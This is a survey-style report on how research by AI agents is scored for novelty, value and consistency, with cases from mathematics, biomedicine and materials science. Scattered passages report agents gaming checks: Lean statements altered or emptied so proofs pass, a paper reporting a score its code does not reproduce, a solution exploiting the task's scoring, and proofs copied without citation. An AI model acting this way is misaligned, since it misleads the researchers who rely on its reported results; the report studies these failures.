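Value is easiest to score when software can measure the result. Zhao and colleagues chose such a task for their study, in which agents repeatedly modify a program that trains a small language model on a fixed compute budget. Each change stays in the program only if it lowers the trained model's error on unseen text.

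Six models had 100 rounds each. Value is the share of rounds in which the change survived:

V = (1/N) × Σ vᵢ,

where N is the number of rounds and vᵢ is 1 if the software kept change i and 0 if it did not. Of the two versions of psychological novelty, exact-match novelty takes account of the values an agent sets, and variable-level novelty only of which variables it changes.

| Model | Variable-level novelty | Exact-match novelty | Historical novelty | Value |
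|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.91 | not available | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.22 | 0.96 | not available | 0.28 |

Zhao and colleagues then compared each score with the total fall in error over the 100 rounds. The correlation with this improvement was 0.788 for variable-level novelty and −0.632 for value, so models whose changes helped more often tended to improve less overall.

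The odd result for the value score may come from its formula, which counts a tiny gain and a large one equally. GPT-5.5 had the highest value score and the lowest variable-level novelty, and in 64 rounds it changed the same variables as in the round before. Across all six models, kept changes that touched a new variable or combination reduced the error about three times as much on average as those that only tried new values.

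The correlation of 0.788 is only weak evidence that exploring widely helps, because it rests on six data points and has a p-value of 0.063, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.98. Zhao and colleagues also tested four scores, and if the four were independent and none mattered, at least one would have a p-value this low about 23% of the time. Timing could explain part of the pattern too, since early rounds are more likely to touch new variables and easy gains are still available then. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether more exploration causes more improvement.

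Historical novelty is the weakest of the four scores, because an idea counts as new whenever no outside source appears in the model's reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro got the highest score, 0.94, although 69 of its 100 proposals changed variables it had already been changing. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can compute the score for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because their raw reasoning is not available.

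These separate scores also don't show how many ideas were creative in the standard sense of being both new and useful. Claude Opus 4.8 had 24 useful changes and 40 that involved new variables, so anywhere from 0 to 24 of its ideas could have been both.

### Measuring value in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures value more finely, by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. They wrote eight unpublished AI research tasks, each with a program that scores the outcome. In a sample task they did not use, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of 5 billion.

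The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. The two rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of their final scores. If the expert finishes at 0.8 after 40 hours and the model first passes 0.8 after 16, the multiplier is 40/16 = 2.5. If the model finishes at 0.5 after 40 hours and the expert had passed 0.5 after 4, it is 4/40 = 0.1. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across tasks, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another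 average to 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers for individual tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more. The whole interval is above 1, so this model chose and interpreted experiments more efficiently than the best expert attempts.

This way of scoring value does not depend on anyone's opinion of the ideas, but it needs a program that scores the outcome. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring program on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The benchmark also gives the model a problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find one worth solving. Researchers still ask experts to judge that. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced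 researchers preferred. The company estimates that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels, even though it concentrated on cases where people agree.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the novelty of 540 final submissions from 18 models. Claude Fable 5.0, with web search, sorted them into four classes:

- **Tuned:** an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published parts.
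- **Modified:** at least one published part with a changed structure.
- **Invented:** at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the models' submissions was classed as invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed, while most from weaker runs were tuned. The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the models' lack of inventions may reflect what anyone tries in 40 hours of computing. A model also assigned the classes, so the usual doubts about novelty judges apply. Still, in these results, a model beat human experts on value with only modest novelty.

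### Ideas that are new one at a time

A score for a single idea cannot show that a system keeps having the same kind of idea. In Fujimura's experiment, agents in separate runs kept turning to satellite data. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale, starting from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. Language models extracted each paper's idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed their own ideas.

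GPT-5.4-mini labeled every idea with one of seven reasons for doing the work, such as a missing explanation, a contradiction, or separate lines of research that someone should connect. It also labeled the method with one of seven types. To measure how evenly a source spreads its ideas over k labels, the researchers used normalized entropy,

H = −(1 / log₂ k) × Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of ideas with each label. H is 1 if all labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same one. If half the ideas share one of seven labels and the rest are spread evenly over the other six, H is about 0.82.

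For the reasons behind the ideas, the human papers scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76. The gap came mainly from one label, connecting separate lines of research, which was the reason behind 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Giving the models summaries of the full papers did not help. Extended reasoning made the problem worse, raising the label's share for one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 49.7% to 71.1%.

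The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets one model against thousands of research groups, and a single group might look just as narrow. The prompt also encourages connections by giving the model several papers and asking for gaps across them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried other prompts and found the same preference, which answers part of the second objection. The result still matters if thousands of groups start using the same few models.

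Studies that measure variety by text similarity need such a comparison even more. An earlier paper, which described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", treated two answers as converging if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, because answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. The earlier paper's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

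### Four kinds of consistency

Developers also score hypotheses and papers for consistency, but published evaluations differ in what the hypothesis or paper should be consistent with. A high score on one kind of consistency implies little about the others.

A hypothesis should not contradict itself, and its conclusions should follow from its assumptions. *Sci-Mind* (2026) presents a mathematical modeling system in which an agent runs a series of yes-or-no checks on whether a modeling plan matches its hypothesis. The score is the product of the answers, each 1 or 0, so a plan that fails any check scores 0 and goes back for revision. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, use a stricter check in which a language model proposes the starting assumptions, a scientist reviews them, and the proof assistant Lean checks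 every step from there to the conclusion.

The scientist's review is essential because any conclusion follows logically from a contradiction. If the assumptions state both that a reaction releases heat and that it does not, Lean will accept a correct proof of any conclusion.

If a hypothesis makes definite predictions, a program can check whether they agree with the measurements. Some systems check much less. *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026), which studies changes in the appearance of cells, uses a program to confirm that each hypothesis cites at least one real observation and one retrieved item. This catches invented citations, but a hypothesis could cite a real observation that contradicts it and still pass.

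**Agreement with accepted knowledge.** *AI4Research* (2025), a survey, describes systems that turn a claim into a structured form and compare it with established principles. Programs can apply only some of these principles. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of science problems, checks units and limiting cases with a program where possible and with a language model otherwise. For example, without air resistance, a stone falls from height h in time √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An answer of 2h/g fails the units check because it has units of seconds squared. To pass the limiting-case check, a formula that includes air resistance should give √(2h/g) when the resistance is zero.

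A paper should be consistent with the work behind it, with numbers that match the logs, a method section that matches the code, and references that exist. The four-part audit of ScientistTwo tested this kind of consistency.

### Listing every hypothesis that fits

Data often fit several hypotheses, and a system that finds one of them may have missed the true one. Usually nobody knows how many hypotheses fit. For *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of puzzle small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits, so they can count how many of these a model finds.

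One kind of puzzle shows a grid from above, with stacks of blocks on some squares, and asks what the stacks might look like from the side. Blocks cannot float, so with two covered squares and a maximum height of three, each stack can have one, two or three blocks, and exactly 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements fit the view from above.

The model makes as many proposals as there are answers, which is nine here. Suppose it proposes heights of 1 and 1 three times, 1 and 2 twice, 2 and 2 twice, 2 and 1 once, and 0 and 2 once. The last proposal is wrong because it leaves a covered square empty.

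- **Validity** is the share of proposals that fit the data: 8 of 9, or 89%.
- **Uniqueness** is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal: 5 of 9, or 56%.
- **Recovery** is the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model found: 4 of 9, or 44%.

A benchmark that scored only consistency with the data would give this model 89%. The other two scores show that it never considered a stack of three.

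On small puzzles with three covered squares and 27 possible answers, GPT-5 recovered 99% of the answers and Claude Opus 4 recovered 49%. On a larger version with 125 answers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 kept a validity of 100%, but their recovery fell to between 65% and 79%. A program that picked fitting answers at random and ignored its earlier picks would recover about 63% in 125 tries. The models could see their earlier proposals, but they did only a little better than this random program.

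Validity can rank models in the wrong order. On the hardest puzzles, which ask for logical rules linking the traits of parents and offspring, GPT-4o had a validity of 68% and GPT-5 65%, but GPT-4o mostly repeated itself and recovered 14% of the rules, while GPT-5 recovered 48%. In a separate test on these puzzles, none of seven models found any of the more complicated rules that fitted the data. Asking for rules of a stated complexity helped four of the models find some, but reduced total recovery for three of the seven. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably need larger puzzles to show the same weakness.

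Chen, Lin and colleagues also applied the method to real measurements of six yeast genes. They listed the logical rules that fitted the growth of strains missing one gene, then added results for strains missing two. The result that shortened the list most was for a pair of genes that yeast cannot survive losing together. A full list therefore also shows which experiment would eliminate the most hypotheses. For most scientific questions, however, nobody can list every possible explanation in advance, so a program can measure validity and uniqueness but not recovery.

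### Tying each claim to its evidence

*ScientistOne*, which supplied the procedure for ScientistTwo's audit, presents a system that records evidence as it works. It first writes a draft in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a line in a log, a score file, a reference or an ablation result. A program confirms that each tag points to an existing source and that the main score is correct. Then a model checks for exaggeration and contradictions, and the system removes claims it cannot support. Because rewording can introduce new errors, the system checks every claim again after writing the full paper.

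The builders tested the tags on 639 numerical claims, and 98% matched the log line their tag pointed to. Numbers counted as matching if they differed by up to 5%, so a paper could report 21.9 where the log has 21.0. In a benchmark comparison, that gap could be larger than the difference between two methods.

ScientistOne and four rival systems worked on the same five problems in computer systems, such as how to divide language models among graphics chips. Each system ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote 15 papers. The score for one problem depends on the hardware, so the check on scores leaves out that problem and covers 12 papers per system.

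| System | Rerunning the code gives the reported score | The solution breaks the rules of the task | References that do not exist | The method section matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (newer version) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
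| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some of the failures are serious. One paper by The AI Scientist reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher score came from a different version that the system had tried during its ablations. In ScientistOne's only mismatch, the paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code contained no language model.

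ScientistOne's builders also designed the audit and built the system to pass this kind of test, so it likely had some advantage. They advise leaving The AI Scientist out of comparisons on rule-breaking and on the match between method and code, because it was designed for training neural networks and adapted badly to these problems. Some failures are also less serious than their labels. The three AutoResearchClaw references counted as nonexistent are one real paper, listed three times under the wrong title.

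In the audit, software can rerun the code and look up references, with a language model helping on near matches. Language models decide the checks on rule-breaking and on the method section by majority vote. In one paper, DeepScientist's solution raised its score by exploiting the way the task measures results, but only two of five votes flagged it, so the paper counts as clean.

Evidence records make a paper easier to trust, but they do little to make it more novel. An automated reviewer gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 2.5 out of 4 for originality and AI-Researcher's papers 2.4. A paper can also be fully consistent and still wrong, because an agent that misreads an experiment early on may repeat the mistake in the log summary, the results and the conclusion.

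### When accepted knowledge is wrong

A consistency score can directly penalize a discovery only if it measures agreement with accepted knowledge. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian counted conservatism among the virtues of a good hypothesis because a small step from existing knowledge is less likely to be a mistake. *Formalising Hypothesis Virtues in Knowledge Graphs* (Nováček, 2015) measures conservatism on a network of concepts whose links represent known relationships. A hypothesis is conservative if each step along its path joins concepts that are close together. An optional second condition favors paths whose ends are far apart.

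The two conditions allow a hypothesis to be both conservative and new. Suppose some papers report that a certain food makes blood flow more easily, and others report that a circulation disorder involves thick blood. The hypothesis that the food relieves the disorder is two small steps from these findings, but perhaps nobody has proposed it. Many other hypotheses that agree with everything known are less interesting because they only extend a known pattern to one more case.

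The measurement works less well for a hypothesis that contradicts what people know. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired a beam of electrons at a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminum and manganese and saw a pattern of spots that looked the same after a tenth of a full turn. At the time, crystallographers believed that the atoms in every crystal repeat at regular intervals, and a theorem shows that no repeating arrangement can have this symmetry. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued that the pattern came from several ordinary crystals that had grown together at an angle.

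A score for agreement with accepted knowledge would have put Pauling's explanation far ahead of Shechtman's. A program could even have made the decision by checking the symmetry against the short list that the theorem allows. Lean would have confirmed the theorem, which is correct. The error was assuming that every crystal repeats. Shechtman had already looked for joined crystals in the alloy and found none, and other laboratories later found more materials of the same kind. In the early 1990s crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal so that it no longer requires repetition, and in 2011 Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

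Most claims that contradict a well-tested theory are wrong, so a filter that rejects them all would usually be right. If a system produced 1,000 such claims and one was correct, the filter would make only one mistake but lose the most important result in the batch. Asking for stronger evidence when a claim contradicts a theory is more useful than lowering its creativity score. In Shechtman's case, that evidence came from searching for joined crystals and from other laboratories repeating the result.

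## How mathematics, biomedicine and materials science establish that a result is new

Crystallographers took about a decade to change their definition of a crystal to include Shechtman's result, whereas a computer can check a mathematician's formal proof within hours. Fields also differ in how they decide that a result is new. We can compare them by asking three questions of each: what shows that a result is correct, what earlier work do people compare it with, and who decides that it is new enough?

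### What a proof checker settles

In the proof assistant Lean, a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program checks every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the code first defines a number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts from two even numbers, a = r + r and b = s + s, and rearranges terms to show that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), so a + b is even, with k = r + s. Lean accepts each rearrangement only if it follows from the rules of logic and previously proved results, many of which come from a shared library called Mathlib.

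Gusev and Bernal Neira explain why readers can believe a model's proof without trusting the model if a program has checked it. The checking program is small enough for people to audit, and a proof that passes without unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong.

Lean can accept a worthless proof. It has a placeholder for assuming a result without proof, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for relying on it. These cases are easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. The list doesn't reveal when a definition has been written to change what the theorem says. In one group of research agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut of this kind.

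Models also misstate theorems without any apparent trick. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a program that translates theorems from papers into Lean, and how new mistakes got past each safeguard Porto added. In the first run, all five translations were empty files, which compile because they contain nothing to check. When Porto required the files to have some content, the model defined "congruent number" so that every number was one. (A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The number 6 is congruent because it is the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, but 1 is not congruent.) After another correction, the definition was right but the theorem was missing.

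Porto compared seven successful translations with the original theorems and found that four were faithful. All four came from papers Porto had used to choose the translating model, and the three from other papers were wrong or incomplete, so the true rate of faithful translation could be well below four in seven.

People make similar mistakes when they write formal statements. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with Lean statements, had to reject a version of Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic, because it followed trivially from a well-known assumption about infinite sets. One good precaution is to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, which he had found with a language model's help. According to Porto, checking the counterexample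 in two proof assistants against a statement registered in advance took only hours.

Like any verifier, Lean does not test for novelty, and it will accept the proof about even numbers however many times people submit it.

### Searching for an earlier proof

Porto points out that searching Mathlib is an unreliable test of novelty, because the library may lack trivial statements that nobody bothered to add and published theorems that nobody has translated into Lean.

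Porto's program first lets Lean's automatic procedures try to prove the theorem, and calls it trivial if one succeeds. Next it searches Mathlib, and then two indexes of ordinary mathematical writing, one with 9.2 million statements, mostly from preprints, and the other with about 8 million from journals going back to 1826. A language model compares the closest matches with the theorem and decides whether each one is equivalent, more general, more specific or different. The program ignores anything published after the paper under test.

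Porto built a test set from papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. The main obstacle was that indexes often didn't contain the earlier results, which tended to predate online preprints. A better similarity measure would not help find those missing results.

A model may have learned the proof it writes from an existing source. Porto describes First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems on which models did better when a problem resembled a published result. In several cases they translated an earlier proof line by line, keeping its notation without citing it.

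### Seven hundred problems labelled open

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems in papers, talks and letters. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that labels each one open or solved. The "open" label means that nobody has reported a solution to the site. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as open.

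In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind used an agent called Aletheia to try all 700 problems then labelled open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, then criticizes and revises it until its own verifier approves the proof or the agent gives up. Mathematicians then graded the remaining proofs.

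| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems labelled open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct under the reading Erdős intended | 13 |
| At least partly new | 4 |

Fifty of the correct answers were useless because they solved problems Erdős had not meant to pose. If a problem about large numbers omits the word "large", for example, a small exception technically answers it. A proof checker would not have helped, since the formal statement could contain the same careless wording.

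Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. In five cases Aletheia identified the published solution. In the other four it produced an answer, and the team later found an earlier one. One of these was problem 397, which Erdős posed in 1980. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as a question from a 2012 exam that helped select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1981 paper had answered another, problem 1089, in an offhand remark, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

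Even the count of four may be too high. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the same study's split as five new and eight known, so at least one result seems to be no longer counted as new. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They also warn that a model can reproduce something from its training data without attribution, and that reading its reasoning cannot rule this out.

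The team's experts also judged how much the four new results mattered, on a scale from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. They rated three as negligible and one, problem 1051, as minor. None was enough for a paper by itself, but the result on problem 1051 led to a more general one that was.

Feng and colleagues say mathematicians very rarely duplicate published results in this way. Their explanation is that many of these problems stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, so nobody noticed when a solution appeared. This is probably right, and it means that the high rate of rediscovery reflects the list of problems as much as the agent. The model behind Aletheia dates from November 2025, and current models solve far more.

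*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom helped to write, also reports that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. It names three exceptions, including problem 90, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. *Nature* describes another, problem 1196. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, solved it with ChatGPT, using a strategy that surprised specialists. It took specialists to recognize that the method was new as well as the answer.

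A system that draws its problems from research papers may be less likely to rediscover forgotten solutions. Experts reviewed 15 results from the system that mined 6,500 candidate problems from such papers and found that one was already known. That share is far below nine in 13, but with so few results the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about a third.

### Famous problems and the question of credit

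Everyone in a field knows that its famous open problems have no published solution, so nobody needs to search for one. A partial result can be just as clearly new if it beats a known record. In August 2026 a Claude model proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie on the critical line, as all of them must if the hypothesis is true. The previous record was about 42%. People have argued about results like these, but not about whether they were new.

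**The Navier–Stokes equations** describe the flow of fluids. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved, in 88 hours, that these equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, said three days later that it "has apparently been settled". The proof does not cover the version without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the problem, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

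The dispute is about where the ideas came from. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to produce such breakdowns with a rough force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI agents, extended this method to smooth forces for two related systems of equations and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding agent.

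A novelty score could not show which account is true, because the theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations was absent from the literature on 8 September either way. Credit depends on what OpenAI's staff and models had seen. The Clay Institute says it will assign credit under its own rules and without hurrying.

**Yang–Mills theory** describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Clay problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues say OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

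**The Riemann hypothesis** concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, and the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it the next day. Their endorsement included confirmation that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, a step that Yates (2026) had singled out for experts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement.

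No person has read the whole proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The theorem is new, but nobody can yet say how much of the method is, because that requires comparing the argument with earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof of an October result, a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians are better able to judge how new its method is.

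The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this disqualifies the Riemann result, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand. They are right that mathematicians want more from a proof than a verdict. But their argument is about the meaning of "proof", and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Terence Tao draws a more practical conclusion in a lecture that McBurnett quotes. He would give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof. If mathematicians follow that advice, they will judge a new proof partly by whether anyone learned something from it.

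### Biomedicine: which part is new?

A laboratory assay is less conclusive than a formal proof check. It shows what happened in one biological system under one set of conditions, and a drug that works on cells in a dish often fails in people. Researchers therefore move from cells to tissue models or animals, and then to clinical trials. The research agents' findings described here are all at the early stages of this process.

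Novelty is also harder to define in biomedicine, because a proposed treatment combines a compound, a disease and an explanation of how the compound affects the disease. Any of these can be new without the others. Drug repurposing, for example, looks for new uses of existing compounds.

#### Leukaemia and liver scarring

Google's AI co-scientist, which ranks hypotheses in a tournament, proposed existing compounds for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers tested selected compounds on four leukaemia cell lines and a non-cancerous control line. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against the KG-1a line and less active against two others, so it may suit only some forms of the disease.

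KIRA6 blocks an enzyme called IRE1α, which a 2016 paper in *Oncotarget* had already proposed as a target in this leukaemia. The new part was the particular compound and its effect on particular cells.

In a separate 2025 study, researchers looked for drugs to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term injury. They tested 25 drugs on human liver organoids, small three-dimensional cultures that reproduce some features of the organ. The co-scientist had recommended three drugs that change how genes are regulated, and two of them significantly reduced scarring.

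In March 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the company Alcyomics told Michael Le Page of *New Scientist* that the effect of these drugs on fibrosis was well established and that nothing was new. Gary Peltz of Stanford, who led the experiments, did not claim that the use was new. Peltz said in defence that two of the three drugs the system chose had worked, while neither of the two drugs Peltz chose did, although more published evidence supported them.

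This reply changes the claim from novelty to judgment, which is reasonable, but five drugs are too few to establish it. If two of the five work and the system picks three at random, it will pick both working drugs 30% of the time.

#### How DNA moves between bacteria

The co-scientist's best-known result concerns gene transfer. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread by packing themselves into the shells of viruses that infect bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how one family of these elements could turn up in many different species. After years of experiments, they had found, but not yet published, that the elements make their own shells and attach them to tails from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. The team put the question to the co-scientist, and within two days its top hypothesis matched their finding.

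The experiments came first here, so they work as a blind test, and the system passed. Novelty depends on the corpus used. The full answer was not in print, but Le Page pointed out that a 2023 paper by the team described how these elements steal viral tails, and that the co-scientist had received it. At that time the team thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The missing step was that they could also use tails from outside it. Penadés replied that everything had been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

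Penadés's description is fair, and by that description the hypothesis is a real example of idea X, whose three claims each appeared in a different earlier paper.

#### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyzes experimental results and suggests what to do next. Its builders applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed helping the cells that support the retina to clear debris. Researchers tested compounds on such cells, and Robin then recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, which inhibits enzymes called ROCK. Thakur reports that a gene that helps move fats out of cells was more active in the treated cells. Robin next suggested ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The gene was also more active in cells treated with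 ripasudil.

The builders claimed that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. That can be true even though researchers had reported in 2016 that Y-27632, another ROCK inhibitor, helps retinal support cells grown from stem cells attach and multiply. A patent examiner would also ask whether the step from that finding to the proposed use of ripasudil would have been obvious to a skilled researcher. No trial has tested ripasudil in patients with the disease, so its value as a treatment for it is unknown.

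Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, works mostly on existing datasets. In runs of up to 12 hours, it alternates between reading papers and analyzing data. Its builders reported seven findings. Three reproduced results from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not read during the run, and the builders presented the other four as new. One of the four came from gene activity in the brains of ageing mice. In a region that Alzheimer's disease attacks early, older neurons made less of certain proteins that keep a distress signal off the cell surface. The builders then found a similar pattern in data from people with the disease.

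That support comes from a second dataset, not from an experiment that changes the proteins to see how the neurons respond. Scientists who checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports judged 79% of them accurate, but only 58% of the statements that interpreted results instead of reporting an analysis or a paper's findings. Claims that a finding is new and important are usually interpretations.

Kosmos and the co-scientist each gained credibility by reaching an answer that scientists had already found. Rediscovery is good evidence that a system can reason correctly, because the answer has independent support. But it cannot show that the system finds new things, because the answer was already known. Rediscoveries and new findings therefore need to be counted separately.

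### Materials science: the same atoms in a different order

A chemist who claims a new inorganic compound has to show which atoms it contains and how they are arranged. The usual check is to grind up the sample, shine X-rays on it and record the angles at which the X-rays scatter strongly. These angles depend on the regular spacing between atoms. The chemist then adjusts a model of the structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

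Ordered and random arrangements of the same atoms can be easy to confuse. If atoms of metal A sit on the black squares of a chessboard and atoms of metal B on the white ones, the pattern repeats every two squares. If the atoms are placed at random, every square is the same on average, so the pattern repeats every square. The ordered arrangement therefore produces a few extra diffraction peaks, which are often weak.

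Predictions usually describe ordered arrangements, because a standard calculation requires a specific atom at each position. Many real compounds are disordered. A laboratory trying to make a predicted ordered compound can therefore produce a disordered one that chemists have known for decades, and report it as a discovery because nobody checked for the extra diffraction peaks that ordering would produce.

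#### The A-Lab

That was the main criticism of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions. Models trained on published papers proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software interpreted the X-ray patterns.

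A few months later, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each product in *PRX Energy* and concluded that none was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also found that the automatic interpretation of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. Ceder conceded that a person could analyze the patterns better, and said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

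The reply defends the robots, which did make compounds without human help, but it leaves little support for the claim that those compounds were new. Because the software misread what was in the sample, any database search was for the wrong compound, so the verifier and the reference corpus failed together.

#### Matching against a database

Later work has tried to account for disorder in the test. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, appeared in *Nature* in January 2025. Its developers count a structure as new if it matches nothing in a reference set of about 850,000 known and computed structures. The matching program treats two ordered arrangements as the same if both could be versions of one disordered compound. On the chessboard, swapping a few A and B atoms therefore does not create a new material.

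The builders also made one of the compounds, TaCr₂O₆. They had asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. They noted that the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered in the real sample. Later in 2025 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the compound was essentially one first reported in 1972, and that the model's training data contained it. If he is right, a matching rule designed for disorder still missed a disordered compound. Such a rule can recognize a known compound only if the database describes it in a form the rule can compare.

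Also in 2025, Konstantin Jakob and colleagues trained models on experimental structures to estimate, before any laboratory work, whether a proposed compound would be disordered. Chemists can use these estimates to identify predictions that need a closer look, but not to determine whether the disordered compound is already known.

Even perfect matching would not settle how different a material must be to count as new, because composition can vary continuously. Copper and nickel, for example, mix in any proportion, but no metallurgist would call an alloy with 51% nickel a discovery if one with 50% were already known. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri raised a similar complaint in 2024 about GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that listed about 380,000 compounds as probably stable. They found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known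 materials.

The three fields therefore set up the test of novelty in quite different ways.

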